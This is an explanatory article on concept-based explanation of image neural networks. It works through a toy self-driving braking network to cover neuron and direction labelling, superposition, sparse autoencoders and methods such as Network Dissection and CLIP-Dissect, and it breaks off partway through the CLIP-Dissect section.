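# Explaining image networks in human concepts, and why self-driving cars are said to need it

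## From activations to words: the problem and what would count as solving it

Concept-based explanation is a branch of machine learning research that tries to describe the inside of an image-processing neural network in terms people already use, such as "wheel", "fur" or "bicycle". A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations whose settings come from training on examples. Engineers use such networks to sort photographs, assess skin lesions and interpret the camera images of self-driving cars. They can inspect every number inside a network, but none of the numbers is labeled with what it represents.

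Most of the research uses ordinary photographs of animals and objects, but the difficulty is easy to see in driving. When a car fails to brake for a cyclist, an engineer wants to know whether the network failed to detect the cyclist or detected the cyclist but still didn't trigger the brakes. The example below is a very small driving network with invented numbers. It takes one image from a forward-facing camera and outputs a brake score, and the car brakes when the score is above zero.

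### From pixels to activations

An image enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The first layer combines neighbouring pixel values into new numbers, the next layer combines those, and so on up to the output. Each number that a layer produces for a given image is an activation. To compute it, the network multiplies every incoming number *a*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢⱼ, adds up the results and applies a fixed function σ, often one that replaces negative sums with zero:

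*a*ⱼ = σ(Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ *a*ᵢ)

Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every image. The activations change with each image.

A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activations. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, one small set of weights slides across the picture and produces a grid of responses called a channel. Researchers usually count the whole channel as one neuron and take the average or maximum of the grid when they need a single number per image.

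Suppose the last layer before the brake score has four neurons (real layers often have hundreds or thousands), and five camera images produce these activations:

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist ahead, in the lane | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Cyclist at the kerb | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Parked motorcycle at the kerb | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Pedestrian at the kerb | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
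| Empty road | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

No single column picks out the bicycles. Neuron 2 is also high for the motorcycle, so it may respond to wheels, and neuron 4 is also high for the pedestrian, so it may respond to upright people. A weighted combination works better. Adding 0.6 times neuron 2 to 0.8 times neuron 4 gives 3.0 and 2.5 for the two cyclists, 1.7 for the pedestrian, 1.2 for the motorcycle and 0.2 for the empty road. Such a combination is called a direction because the four activations are the coordinates of a point in a four-dimensional space, and the weights define a line through that space. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) builds on the hypothesis that networks generally represent concepts as directions. Directions also matter because a layer may represent more features than it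 has neurons, which is called superposition.

A concept is a property that a person can recognise and name. In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis define concepts as abstractions that generalise from particular instances, ranging from colour and orientation through texture to object parts, whole objects and groups. They traced how VGG16, an older image classifier, arrives at the category "tow truck". In the early layers, they found oriented patterns and a brown colour feeding into a green-and-brown oriented pattern. In the middle layers, wheels and patches of asphalt combined into what they describe as a wheel on the road. Near the output, both the truck and its background (road, trees, people, the car under tow) strongly influenced the answer. Their algorithm found groups of similar image patches, and people named the groups after looking at them. Similarly, the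 driving network produces the value 3.0, and an engineer claims that it means "bicycle".

### Why the numbers arrive without names

During training, the network produces a brake score for an image, and an algorithm compares that score with the correct answer. The algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over many images. The error depends only on the output, so training does not require the network to represent wheels and people in separate neurons. Even if it does, training does not favor a particular neuron for either, because swapping neurons 2 and 4, along with all the weights leading into and out of them, would leave the brake score unchanged for every possible image.

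Training also doesn't require the network to use the property a person would have chosen. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) uses the well-known example of a classifier that separates huskies from wolves mostly by the background, snow or grass, rather than by the animal. The background was enough to tell them apart in its training photographs. A driving network whose training images showed most bicycles in painted cycle lanes could similarly learn to react to the paint and still score well on similar images.

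### Heatmaps show where

The most common way to explain an image network is with a heatmap, also called a saliency map or attribution map, which colours each pixel by its estimated importance for one output but doesn't name anything. Some methods calculate how strongly the output would change if the pixel changed a little. Others cover up patches of the image and record how the output changes.

If a heatmap for the cyclist in the lane highlights the lower half of the bicycle, an engineer can't conclude that the network saw a bicycle. Wheels, moving legs, a shadow or a strip of lane paint could all produce a highlight in the same place. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example with a bird, the northern flicker. The heatmap highlights the head, with its black eye and red stripe,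 but doesn't show whether the colour or the shape mattered, or how much either mattered compared with the feathers. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) still describes the link from important pixels to meaningful concepts as a weak point of many visual explanation methods.

Colin and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice with 1,150 people recruited online. Participants studied images together with a network's answers, some with heatmaps and some without, and then had to predict its answers on new images without heatmaps. On the huskies and wolves, people who had not seen heatmaps predicted correctly 62.9% of the time after three training sessions, compared with 84.1% for people who had seen heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a widely used method. Heatmaps also helped on a leaf-classification task, but none of the six methods tested helped on a pair of fox species that the network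 often confused. Of the several explanations Colin and colleagues checked, visual similarity fit the results best: when the highlighted regions of two classes look alike, knowing the region is of little use. A heatmap can draw attention to a snowy background, but the shape of a fox's ear needs more explanation.

Concepts are supposed to supply this missing "what". Achtibat and colleagues tested this with two classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a thick black border around the image. They showed people explanations and asked whether the border had affected the prediction. One set of explanations came from a concept method, which pairs each internal channel with its own heatmap and a set of example images. With these, people correctly detected the border's influence 89.1% of the time and correctly ruled it out 72.6% of the time, compared with 74.9% and 52.6% for Grad-CAM. The participants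 knew in advance which flaw to look for, which is much easier than finding an unknown one. The results are also a reason not to judge explanations by how they feel. People who saw heatmaps from a method called Integrated Gradients performed close to chance but reported the highest confidence of any group, while the concept explanations got the lowest ratings for clarity.

### Label the network, or build it around the labels

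An engineer can try to connect the word "bicycle" to something inside the car's network in two ways. The survey *xAI-CV* (2025) distinguishes methods that explain the network after training, without changing it, from methods that make explanation part of its design.

Canizales and colleagues describe two steps for labelling a finished network. The researcher first finds the network's internal encoding of a concept, typically a direction, and then measures its influence on the output. This works on existing networks and does not reduce their driving performance. But the label is a hypothesis about a network trained without it, and it may be wrong.

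The alternative is a concept bottleneck model, a network that computes its final decision only from scores for named concepts. The driving network would first output scores for concepts such as "bicycle", "pedestrian" and "object in lane", then calculate the brake score from those alone. Training penalises wrong concept scores as well as wrong decisions, so somebody has to choose the concepts before training and supply examples of each. If nobody thought of "child's scooter", the network has no score meant for one. A score may also carry information besides the concept it is named after, so the designer still has to check what each score represents.

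### Three tests for a label

Suppose the engineer gives the label "bicycle" to the direction found earlier, 0.6 times neuron 2 plus 0.8 times neuron 4. Whether the label is good depends on what the engineer wants it for, and researchers check labels in three ways that can give conflicting results.

A label passes the **match test** if it matches what the unit responds to. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use "unit" for any part of a network that yields a single number for each input, whether a neuron, a direction or a feature found by an algorithm. They treat a label as an approximation of the function from input to activation, so a good label has to predict low values as well as high ones. "Bicycle" does this in the table, because both cyclists score 2.5 or more and everything else scores below 2. "Vehicle" is too broad, since the motorcycle scores only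 1.2, and "bicycle in the lane" is too narrow, since the cyclist at the kerb scores 2.5. An engineer who looked only at the two highest-scoring images could easily have chosen "vehicle", because both images contain one.

**The effect test checks whether the unit affects the output.** Suppose the network computes its brake score as 2 times neuron 3 minus 0.5 times neuron 1. The cyclist in the lane produces a score of 2.9, and the car brakes. The engineer then removes the "bicycle" direction from the activations, which here sets neurons 2 and 4 to zero. The score is still 2.9, so the unit has no effect on braking, even though its label is accurate. The cyclist at the kerb scores −0.4, the same as the pedestrian and the parked motorcycle, and the car drives on because the network brakes only for things in its lane.

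The opposite failure is also possible, where a neuron strongly affects the output but its label is wrong. An engineer who had seen only the first image might label neuron 3 "bicycle". Setting neuron 3 to zero lowers the brake score from 2.9 to −0.1, but a fallen crate would activate the neuron just as strongly.

Real networks show the same split. Achtibat and colleagues found a channel in an image classifier, number 446, that responds to buttons and keys, including those on a remote control. When they traced the prediction "remote control" back through the network, they attributed none of the prediction to this channel. It mattered for "typewriter keyboard" instead. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a language-model feature that is active on words like "on" and certain verbs, but mainly makes the model write phrases such as "based on". Someone labelling that feature from its inputs alone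 would get its function wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish how the input produces an activation from how the activation affects the output, and hold that an ideal explanation covers both, with different wording for each if necessary.

Checking the effect can also mislead. Canizales and colleagues count a concept as necessary for an output if erasing it changes that output, but they note that erasing one concept may in practice disturb others. If "bicycle" and "pedestrian" overlap inside the network, as they do in neuron 4, erasing one weakens the other, and an engineer may attribute the output to the wrong concept. *From Input to Output* (2026), also on language models, examines a low-compute method that estimates a feature's effect from the network's weights without changing any activation. In early layers, the method tends to return words resembling those that activated the feature,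 so a researcher who relies on it may just be repeating the match test.

**An explanation passes the usefulness test if it helps a person predict or correct the system.** The prediction half of the test is called simulatability. In *ConSim* (2025), a person or a language model receives an explanation, studies examples of a network's answers, and then guesses its answers on new samples. The fox experiment had the same form. Colin and colleagues hid the heatmaps during the guessing stage because an explanation that merely encoded the network's answer would otherwise earn a perfect score without teaching anyone anything.

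A label can pass the other two tests and still be of little help here. Suppose the engineer repairs the driving network by adding 0.2 times the "bicycle" direction to the brake score. The label is accurate, and the direction now affects braking. For the cyclist at the kerb, the repair adds 0.5 to the score, raising it from −0.4 to 0.1, and the car brakes. If the same cyclist is beside a wider road, neuron 1 rises from 0.8 to 1.2, the score falls to −0.1, and the car does not brake. A safety driver whose screen shows "bicycle: 2.5" both times cannot tell from it which time the car will brake.

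Colin and colleagues found a similar gap in their data. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it describes what actually determined the output. A complete list of a network's weights would be entirely faithful but no use to a safety driver. Researchers often score a heatmap's faithfulness by deleting the pixels it marks as important and measuring how far the network's confidence falls. In the study, these scores were a poor guide to which heatmaps helped people, and higher-scoring heatmaps may even have been slightly less helpful.

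The most direct evidence on correction comes from *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025). Earlier work had shown that concept bottleneck models become more accurate when a program replaces their wrong concept scores with the right ones. This study had people make the corrections instead. Twelve participants with dermatology expertise each judged ten images of skin lesions, with a concept bottleneck model as a second opinion, and 104 lay people played blackjack with a model suggesting moves. Some could drag a slider to change a concept score and watch the model's suggestion update. Compared with standard networks, the concept models brought people's decisions closer to the model's, but did not make those decisions significantly more accurate. Using the sliders often increased trust in the model, sometimes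 without justification. Only 7 of the 12 experts and 23 of the 52 lay people who had sliders used them, and the skin model was right on just 70% of the images in the study, so a better model or more practised users might do better. Still, the results show that an accuracy gain measured with automatic corrections may not carry over when people make the corrections.

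## Choosing what to label: neurons, directions or learned features

The engineer in the driving example attached the label "bicycle" to a direction, a mixture of neurons 2 and 4. The engineer could instead have labelled a single neuron or a learned feature, which is a direction that an algorithm finds by rebuilding the network's activations from a few active parts. The engineer chooses what to label before looking for a word, and a better word can't fix a bad choice. For example, no single label fits a neuron that responds to both bicycles and shop awnings.

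Neurons already exist in the network, so labelling them needs no extra training or approximation. But researchers disagreed early on about whether a single neuron is any more meaningful than an arbitrary mixture of neurons.

### The dispute over single neurons

A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the images that activate it most and look for what they share. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tried the same procedure on random directions. A single neuron is itself a direction, with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on all the others. They used random weights instead and collected the images with the highest weighted sums of activations. They tested a handwritten-digit classifier and AlexNet, an early photograph classifier, using images from outside the training set. The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in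 common as those for a single neuron. For example, the top images for one neuron were digits with a diagonal stroke, and those for one random direction were digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual neurons.

But they judged the groups by eye and looked only at the strongest responses. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced this judgement with a count. For each of the 256 neurons in one layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, they compared the image regions where it was most active with the pixels people had marked for each of 1,197 concepts. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if the two overlapped enough.

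They then rotated the layer's axes by multiplying its 256 activations by a random rotation matrix *Q*. This turns each coordinate into a mixture of all 256 neurons but loses no information. If *f* is the network up to this layer and *g* is the rest, then *g*(*Q*ᵀ*Q f*(*x*)) = *g*(*f*(*x*)), so a network that first undoes the rotation gives the same answers. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, whereas it should have stayed about the same if any direction were as meaningful as a neuron. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew with the angle.

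A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), helps to explain why the two studies disagreed. A direction's top images can make it look more meaningful than it is. One random mixture seemed to detect heads consistently in its top images, but matched heads less well over the whole dataset.

The rotation test shows that the neurons in this layer match human concepts better than random directions do. One plausible reason is that the network applies its fixed function σ to each neuron separately, which sets them apart from other directions. But the test doesn't compare neurons with the best available directions, and Bau and colleagues note that a concept often lines up with a combination of several neurons. Their count also misses any concept absent from the marked images.

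### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Some neurons, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated concepts. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, as only one possible cause of polysemanticity.

A layer with two neurons is enough to show how superposition works. Suppose the layer has to represent three features (bicycle, traffic cone and puddle) and its activations can be negative. Two perpendicular directions would leave no room for the third feature, so the network spaces all three evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart:

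bicycle = (1, 0), cone = (−0.5, 0.87), puddle = (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are present, the network adds their directions together. To read one feature back, the next layer multiplies each of the two activations by the matching component of that feature's direction and adds the results.

| In the image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Bicycle reading | Cone reading | Puddle reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
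| Bicycle | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cone | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Puddle | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Bicycle and cone | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Cone and puddle | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single feature gives a reading of 1 on its own direction and −0.5 on the other two. If the next layer replaces negative values with zero, it recovers the feature perfectly. With two features present, both of their readings drop to 0.5, so two clearly visible objects register as faint ones. With all three present, the readings cancel to zero, as they would for an empty road.

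Neither neuron has a single meaning. Neuron 1 has the same value for a cone as for a puddle, and its response to a bicycle halves when a cone is next to it. Neuron 2 is positive for a cone and negative for a puddle, but it is zero for a bicycle, for an empty road, and for a cone and puddle together. If all three directions were turned by 60 degrees, each would still have one meaning, but neuron 1 would have a value of 0.5 for both bicycles and puddles, which is the usual picture of a polysemantic neuron.

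This arrangement works only if the features rarely occur together. If each of three features appears independently in 1% of images, about 1% of the images containing any of them contain more than one. If each appears in half of all images, the share rises to 57%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes rare features as natural candidates for superposition, and suggests that frequent or safety-critical features may require cleaner directions. But training gives safety-critical features special treatment only if the penalties for errors reflect their importance. Otherwise, the feature for a rare but dangerous object on the road could share neurons with the feature for something harmless.

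Real layers often have hundreds of neurons rather than two. With that many dimensions, a network can fit many more directions than neurons while keeping most of them nearly perpendicular, so they interfere with each other much less than in the example.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found both clean and polysemantic neurons in the same layer of a small artificial network, as researchers had seen in real networks. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, the share of polysemantic neurons increases with depth. This may be because later layers represent rarer things, such as floppy ears rather than simple edges. The paper presents superposition as likely in real networks, but its exact geometry as much less certain.

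This makes directions more attractive than neurons. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that many learned features are substantially less polysemantic than individual neurons, and that some of them affect what the model does. Individual neurons can still be useful, though. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) found single neurons that match "tree" in networks trained without any tree labels.

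### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

An engineer who knows which concept to look for can use example images to find its direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for directions without a list of concepts. It is a small separate network trained to rebuild one layer's activations from a few learned directions, and it leaves the original network unchanged.

The first part, the encoder, turns the activations *x* into one value for each learned feature:

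*z*ᵢ = max(0, *w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

The weights *w*ᵢ and the offset *b*ᵢ determine how strongly feature *i* responds. The second part, the decoder, multiplies each value by that feature's direction *d*ᵢ and adds the results to a fixed offset *b*:

*x̂* = *b* + Σᵢ *z*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions so that *x̂* comes close to *x*. Without a further restriction, the SAE could use a large number of features for every image, and they would be no easier to name than neurons. One remedy is an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of all feature values to the error:

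loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *z*ᵢ

A larger λ leaves fewer features active, but also pushes the remaining values below those that would give the best reconstruction. A top-k SAE avoids this penalty by keeping only the *k* largest feature values and setting the rest to zero.

An SAE can learn the right directions and still compute the wrong feature values. Suppose an SAE for the two-neuron layer has learned the right three directions and uses them in both encoder and decoder, with all offsets at zero. A bicycle alone gives the feature values 1, 0 and 0, which rebuild the activations exactly. A bicycle and a cone together give 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which rebuild activations only half as large as the originals. The correct values are 1, 1 and 0, but this encoder can't produce them in one pass.

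The designer also chooses the dictionary size, which is the number of learned features. A small dictionary may merge several concepts into one feature, and a large one may split one concept across several features. Some features may also be dead, meaning they are never active on any image.

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, which began as an undergraduate project, Sharma (2026) applied an SAE to one layer of a network that recognises aircraft families. The layer produces 768 activations at each of 49 positions in an image, and the SAE expanded each set of 768 into 8,192 features. Its reconstruction explained 99.8% of the variation in activations on test images. Several features matched recognisable parts, such as cockpit regions or the struts between a biplane's wings. But a nearly perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee that each feature has one meaning.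 One feature mostly responded to rear landing gear but also responded to engines, though only those of the Boeing 737.

A good reconstruction can also lose information the decision depends on. In the five driving images, replacing only neuron 3 with its average value of 0.3 would preserve 84% of the variation. But neuron 3 signals whether something is in the lane. With it fixed at its average, the brake score for the cyclist, the motorcycle and the pedestrian at the kerb would rise from −0.4 to 0.2, and the car would brake for all three.

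Much of the recent work on larger image models uses DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled photographs and which many vision systems now build on. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found features that respond to the shadows of dogs, and others that respond to barbers but not their clients. They also found virtually no dead features in three standard SAE designs with a dictionary of 2,000 features, so dead features aren't inevitable.

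Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a dictionary of 32,000 features on DINOv2, with at most 8 active for each small patch of an image. Classification relied partly on "Elsewhere" features, which are active everywhere except on the target object. An engineer who named such a feature after the patches where it is active would call it "background" and miss its connection to the object.

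### Whether retraining gives the same features

An SAE starts training from random weights, set by a seed, and a different seed can produce a different dictionary. If a "bicycle" feature appears in one dictionary but not in another, it may come from the SAE's training rather than from the driving network.

To measure this, researchers pair each feature in one dictionary with one in the other so that the paired directions match as closely as possible. They then average the cosine of the angle between the directions in each pair, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For top-k SAEs on DINOv2, *Archetypal SAE* reports an average of 0.54 over four runs. It describes this as roughly half of the concepts reappearing with a new seed, although the average could be the same if nearly every direction had shifted.

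The proposed solution was to tie the features to real data. In an archetypal SAE, each direction has to be a weighted average of actual activations. In practice, the average uses 32,000 cluster centres that summarise those activations. A relaxed version, which allows small departures from the averages, scored 0.93 on the same measure and rebuilt the activations about as well as a top-k SAE.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that this stability comes from the experimental design. The archetypal runs all started with identical dictionaries because they used the same cluster centres, whereas the ordinary SAEs started from different random dictionaries. Using a small language model, they gave the archetypal runs random starts too and measured how far each feature was from its nearest counterpart in the other run. The constraint made agreement worse, with an average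 distance after training of about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for ordinary top-k SAEs.

They also found that the cosine measure can exaggerate stability when all activations share a large offset, as they do in DINOv2. The evidence no longer supports the claim that archetypal SAEs solve the problem, although tying features to real data may have other benefits.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trace part of the instability to the encoder weakness shown in the bicycle-and-cone example. Their method drops the encoder and searches for the best feature values separately for each input. They first tested it on artificial activations, where they knew the true directions. With 768 dimensions and about 3,000 true features, top-k SAEs recovered the directions almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. With about 12,000 features, that average fell to 0.18, while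 the new method still recovered them almost perfectly.

Across two image models and two language models, its dictionaries agreed between seeds 17.6% better than the average of six SAE designs. In the artificial data, agreement between seeds also correlated with recovery of the true features, which is some reason to treat agreement as a useful check. But Choi and colleagues built that data from sparse combinations of directions, so the result can't show that real networks work the same way.

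Agreement between directions still leaves open whether two features have the same effect. They can point the same way but be active on different parts of an image. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and on SigLIP, a vision-language model. Li removed a feature from one SAE, separately removed its partner from another, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output, δ and δ′:

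error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25, which allows the second change to be half the size of the first if it points the same way. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the partners, so the matches were not arbitrary. Li trained the SAEs on only 4,000 images, and in one setting an average of 552 features were active on each patch, many more than the few an SAE is meant to use. Larger and sparser SAEs might do better or worse.

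Unstable features may matter less than you would expect from their number. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and make predictions. Individual unstable features had little effect, but as a group they covered similar regions of the activation space across seeds, with each SAE dividing those regions differently. The unstable features responded mostly to rare surface forms, but this pattern was found in language models and may not hold for images.

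### When a concept isn't a single direction

SAEs rely on the linear representation hypothesis. In the version that *Into the Rabbit Hull* uses, an activation vector is a weighted sum of directions, *a* = Σᵢ *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ. There are many more directions than neurons, any two directions are nearly perpendicular, and only a few weights *z*ᵢ are nonzero for any input. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) separates linear representation from superposition, which is having more directions than neurons. A network with enough neurons could represent every concept as a direction without superposition.

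Colour shows how the hypothesis can fail. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) treats a concept as a shape, so a quantity that runs from low to high may form a curve in the activation space, and a circular one may form a loop. Hue is circular, running from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. If a network places hues evenly around a circle, the direction pointing to red gives a reading of 1 for red and 0.5 for both yellow and magenta, which lie 60 degrees to either side. Telling yellow from magenta requires a second direction. Any two perpendicular directions in the same plane would work equally well, so two SAE runs could find different pairs. Some of the instability between seeds may therefore come from concepts that need more than one direction.

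*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) tested 46 image models on concepts including number, age and object identity. It found "fragmented linearity", meaning that a concept follows a direction locally, but that direction doesn't necessarily hold across its whole range. A "distance to the car ahead" direction found in city traffic might therefore not work on a motorway, so an engineer would have to check it in both settings. Models similar to CLIP, a vision-language model, had more consistent directions than classifiers trained on labelled categories.

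*Into the Rabbit Hull* reports further departures from the hypothesis in DINOv2. Three features that encode position in the image were active across the entire dataset, although the hypothesis requires features to be rarely active. Many directions formed tight clusters instead of being nearly perpendicular, and some opposite concepts, such as white and black shirts, had opposite directions. The archetypal SAE used in this study may have caused some of the clustering. In the earlier comparison on DINOv2, the most similar pair of directions had a cosine of 0.97 in the relaxed archetypal dictionary and 0.73 in a top-k dictionary.

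Fel, Wang and colleagues propose that concepts are regions around typical examples. A patch showing a rabbit would be close to "rabbit" among animals and close to "brown" among colours, and its activations would be the sum of those positions. If so, pushing the activations towards "rabbit" should help only until they reach the "rabbit" region. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, and other geometries could produce the same observations.

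### Which unit to use

An engineer who already suspects that a car overlooks cyclists can collect images with and without bicycles and look for a direction that separates them, but this method can't reveal a concept that nobody thought of. Learned features are better suited to finding out what else the network represents, though they require training an SAE and checking it. Single neurons are a reasonable first look in a convolutional network, since they need no extra training and Bau and colleagues found that they match human concepts much better than random directions do.

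A neuron is a poor choice if the images that activate it most show unrelated things, or if its label fits those images but not the ones that activate it moderately. Comparing the neuron with random directions guards against the mistake in the 2013 study. A direction is suspect if day and night images give very different versions of it, or if pushing the activations further along it stops strengthening the concept.

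For learned features, the engineer should train the SAE more than once and check whether removing matching features has the same effect in each run. Many dead or duplicate features suggest a badly chosen dictionary size, and hundreds of active features per patch mean the decomposition isn't sparse. The engineer should also run the network on the rebuilt activations, because a change in its decisions means the SAE has lost something the network uses.

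In transformers, the design behind DINOv2 and SigLIP, each patch also receives information from the others. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) point out in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* that a feature can therefore be active on patches far from the pixels that caused it. If a "bicycle" feature is active on a patch of sky, the engineer should trace that activation back to the pixels before rejecting the feature.

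## Finding words for a unit

After choosing a neuron, direction or learned feature, the engineer has to label it. Looking through the images that activate each neuron most takes too long for a layer with hundreds of neurons, so researchers have automated the search for labels. All the procedures for labelling units in an already trained network start by running the network on a set of probe images and recording each unit's activations. They differ mainly in the words they can return. The oldest picks from about a thousand concepts that people have marked in images, while some newer ones can generate any phrase.

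### Comparing activations with marked regions

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues used in the rotation test, has the most restricted vocabulary. It relies on Broden, a dataset that merges several collections of images with labelled pixels. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

For each neuron, the procedure collects the grid of responses to every image and finds the threshold that only the top 0.5% of all those responses exceed. It then enlarges each grid to the size of the image and treats every pixel above the threshold as active. Finally, it compares the active pixels *M* with the pixels *L* marked for a concept, using a score called intersection over union (IoU):

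IoU = Σ|*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ|*M* ∪ *L*|

The top of the fraction is the number of pixels that are both active and marked, and the bottom is the number that are active, marked or both. Each number is a total over the whole dataset.

Suppose a neuron is active on 200 pixels of a photograph, including 100 of the 300 pixels covered by a bicycle. The union is 200 + 300 − 100 = 400 pixels, so the IoU for "bicycle" is 100/400 = 0.25. The bicycle's wheels cover 110 pixels, and the neuron is active on 90 of them, so the IoU for "wheel" is 90/220 = 0.41. A second photograph shows a motorcycle, and the neuron is again active on 200 pixels, including 90 of the 110 wheel pixels. Over both photographs, the score for "wheel" stays at 180/440 = 0.41, but the score for "bicycle" drops to 100/600 = 0.17. Network Dissection keeps the concept with the highest score, so it labels the neuron "wheel". If nobody had marked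 wheels in the dataset, it would have returned "bicycle".

Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector if its IoU was above 0.04. Even useful detectors often have low scores, so this threshold is less lenient than it sounds. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* describes detectors for buses and aeroplanes as good at an IoU above 0.25. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, a neuron with an IoU of 0.09 for "airplane" still distinguished aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy on a separate dataset, where guessing would give 50%.

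The test is harder to pass for large concepts. Only 0.5% of a neuron's responses count as active, so if road covered 15% of all the pixels in a set of driving images, a neuron active only on road would score at most 0.5/15 ≈ 0.03 and fail. An engineer would need a different activation threshold for concepts that fill much of the image.

To find out how many neurons Network Dissection labels well, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 highly activating images for each neuron and asked whether a phrase described most of the highlighted patches. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, 194 of the 256 neurons had a human-written description that these raters accepted. They also accepted Network Dissection's label for 71% of those 194. In the first layer, they accepted its labels for only 37% of the neurons with a valid human description. Early layers respond to simple patterns, and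 Broden contains few words for them.

The 2020 version replaced the hand-marked regions with a segmentation model, a network that assigns each pixel to a category. The model covered 1,825 concepts. The 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 matched 93 distinct concepts: 51 objects, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Several neurons often matched the same concept, so 93 is not the number of labelled neurons.

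Adding a word takes a lot of work with either version. To add "cyclist signalling left", someone would have to outline such cyclists in many images, or train a segmentation model on outlines someone else had drawn.

### Matching a unit to a word list

A vision-language model can replace the outlines. CLIP, the one researchers use most for this, has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers of the same length, called an embedding, so an image and a phrase become points in the same space.

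The two encoders learn together from images paired with text. Each training step computes the cosine similarity between every image and every text in a batch of *N* pairs, then adjusts the encoders to raise it for the *N* correct pairs and lower it for the mismatched ones. A photograph of a cyclist therefore ends up close to "a man riding a bicycle" and far from "a bowl of soup". To classify a new image, CLIP compares it with a list of possible names and picks the closest.

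*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) used this space to label neurons without any marked regions. The method needs the network, a set of unlabelled probe images and a list of words, mostly the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP first scores every image against every word. The method then records the neuron's average activation on each image and looks for the word whose scores across the images best fit those activations.

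The choice of fit matters a great deal. A word such as "street" suits nearly every image from a car's camera, so it would also suit the top images of nearly every neuron. One of their scoring formulas corrects for this:

score(*t*) = log *p*(*t* | *B*) − λ log *p*(*t*)

Here *B* is the set of images that activate the neuron most, and *p*(*t* | *B*) is the probability that word *t* describes all of them. The second term, *p*(*t*), is the average of that probability over all the neurons in the layer, and λ sets how heavily the formula penalises words that fit everything.

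Neuron 2 in the driving network was most active for the motorcycle and the two cyclists. With a list of only three words and invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| | "wheel" | "bicycle" | "street" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked motorcycle | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Cyclist in the lane | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Cyclist at the kerb | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Product, *p*(*t* \| *B*) | 0.036 | 0.009 | 0.080 |
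| Average over the layer's neurons, *p*(*t*) | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.100 |
| Ratio | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

"Street" has the highest product but the lowest ratio. When λ is 1, subtracting the logarithms ranks the words in the same order as the ratios, so the label is "wheel". Oikarinen and Weng's final version uses the 100 images that activate the unit most and gives slightly less weight to the lower-ranked ones.

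One test of the method used the final layer of an image classifier, where the right answer is known because each neuron stands for one category. When the word list consisted of the 1,000 category names, the method found the exact name for 95% of the neurons. Using plain cosine similarity to compare the activation profile with CLIP's scores found the exact name for only 15.9%.

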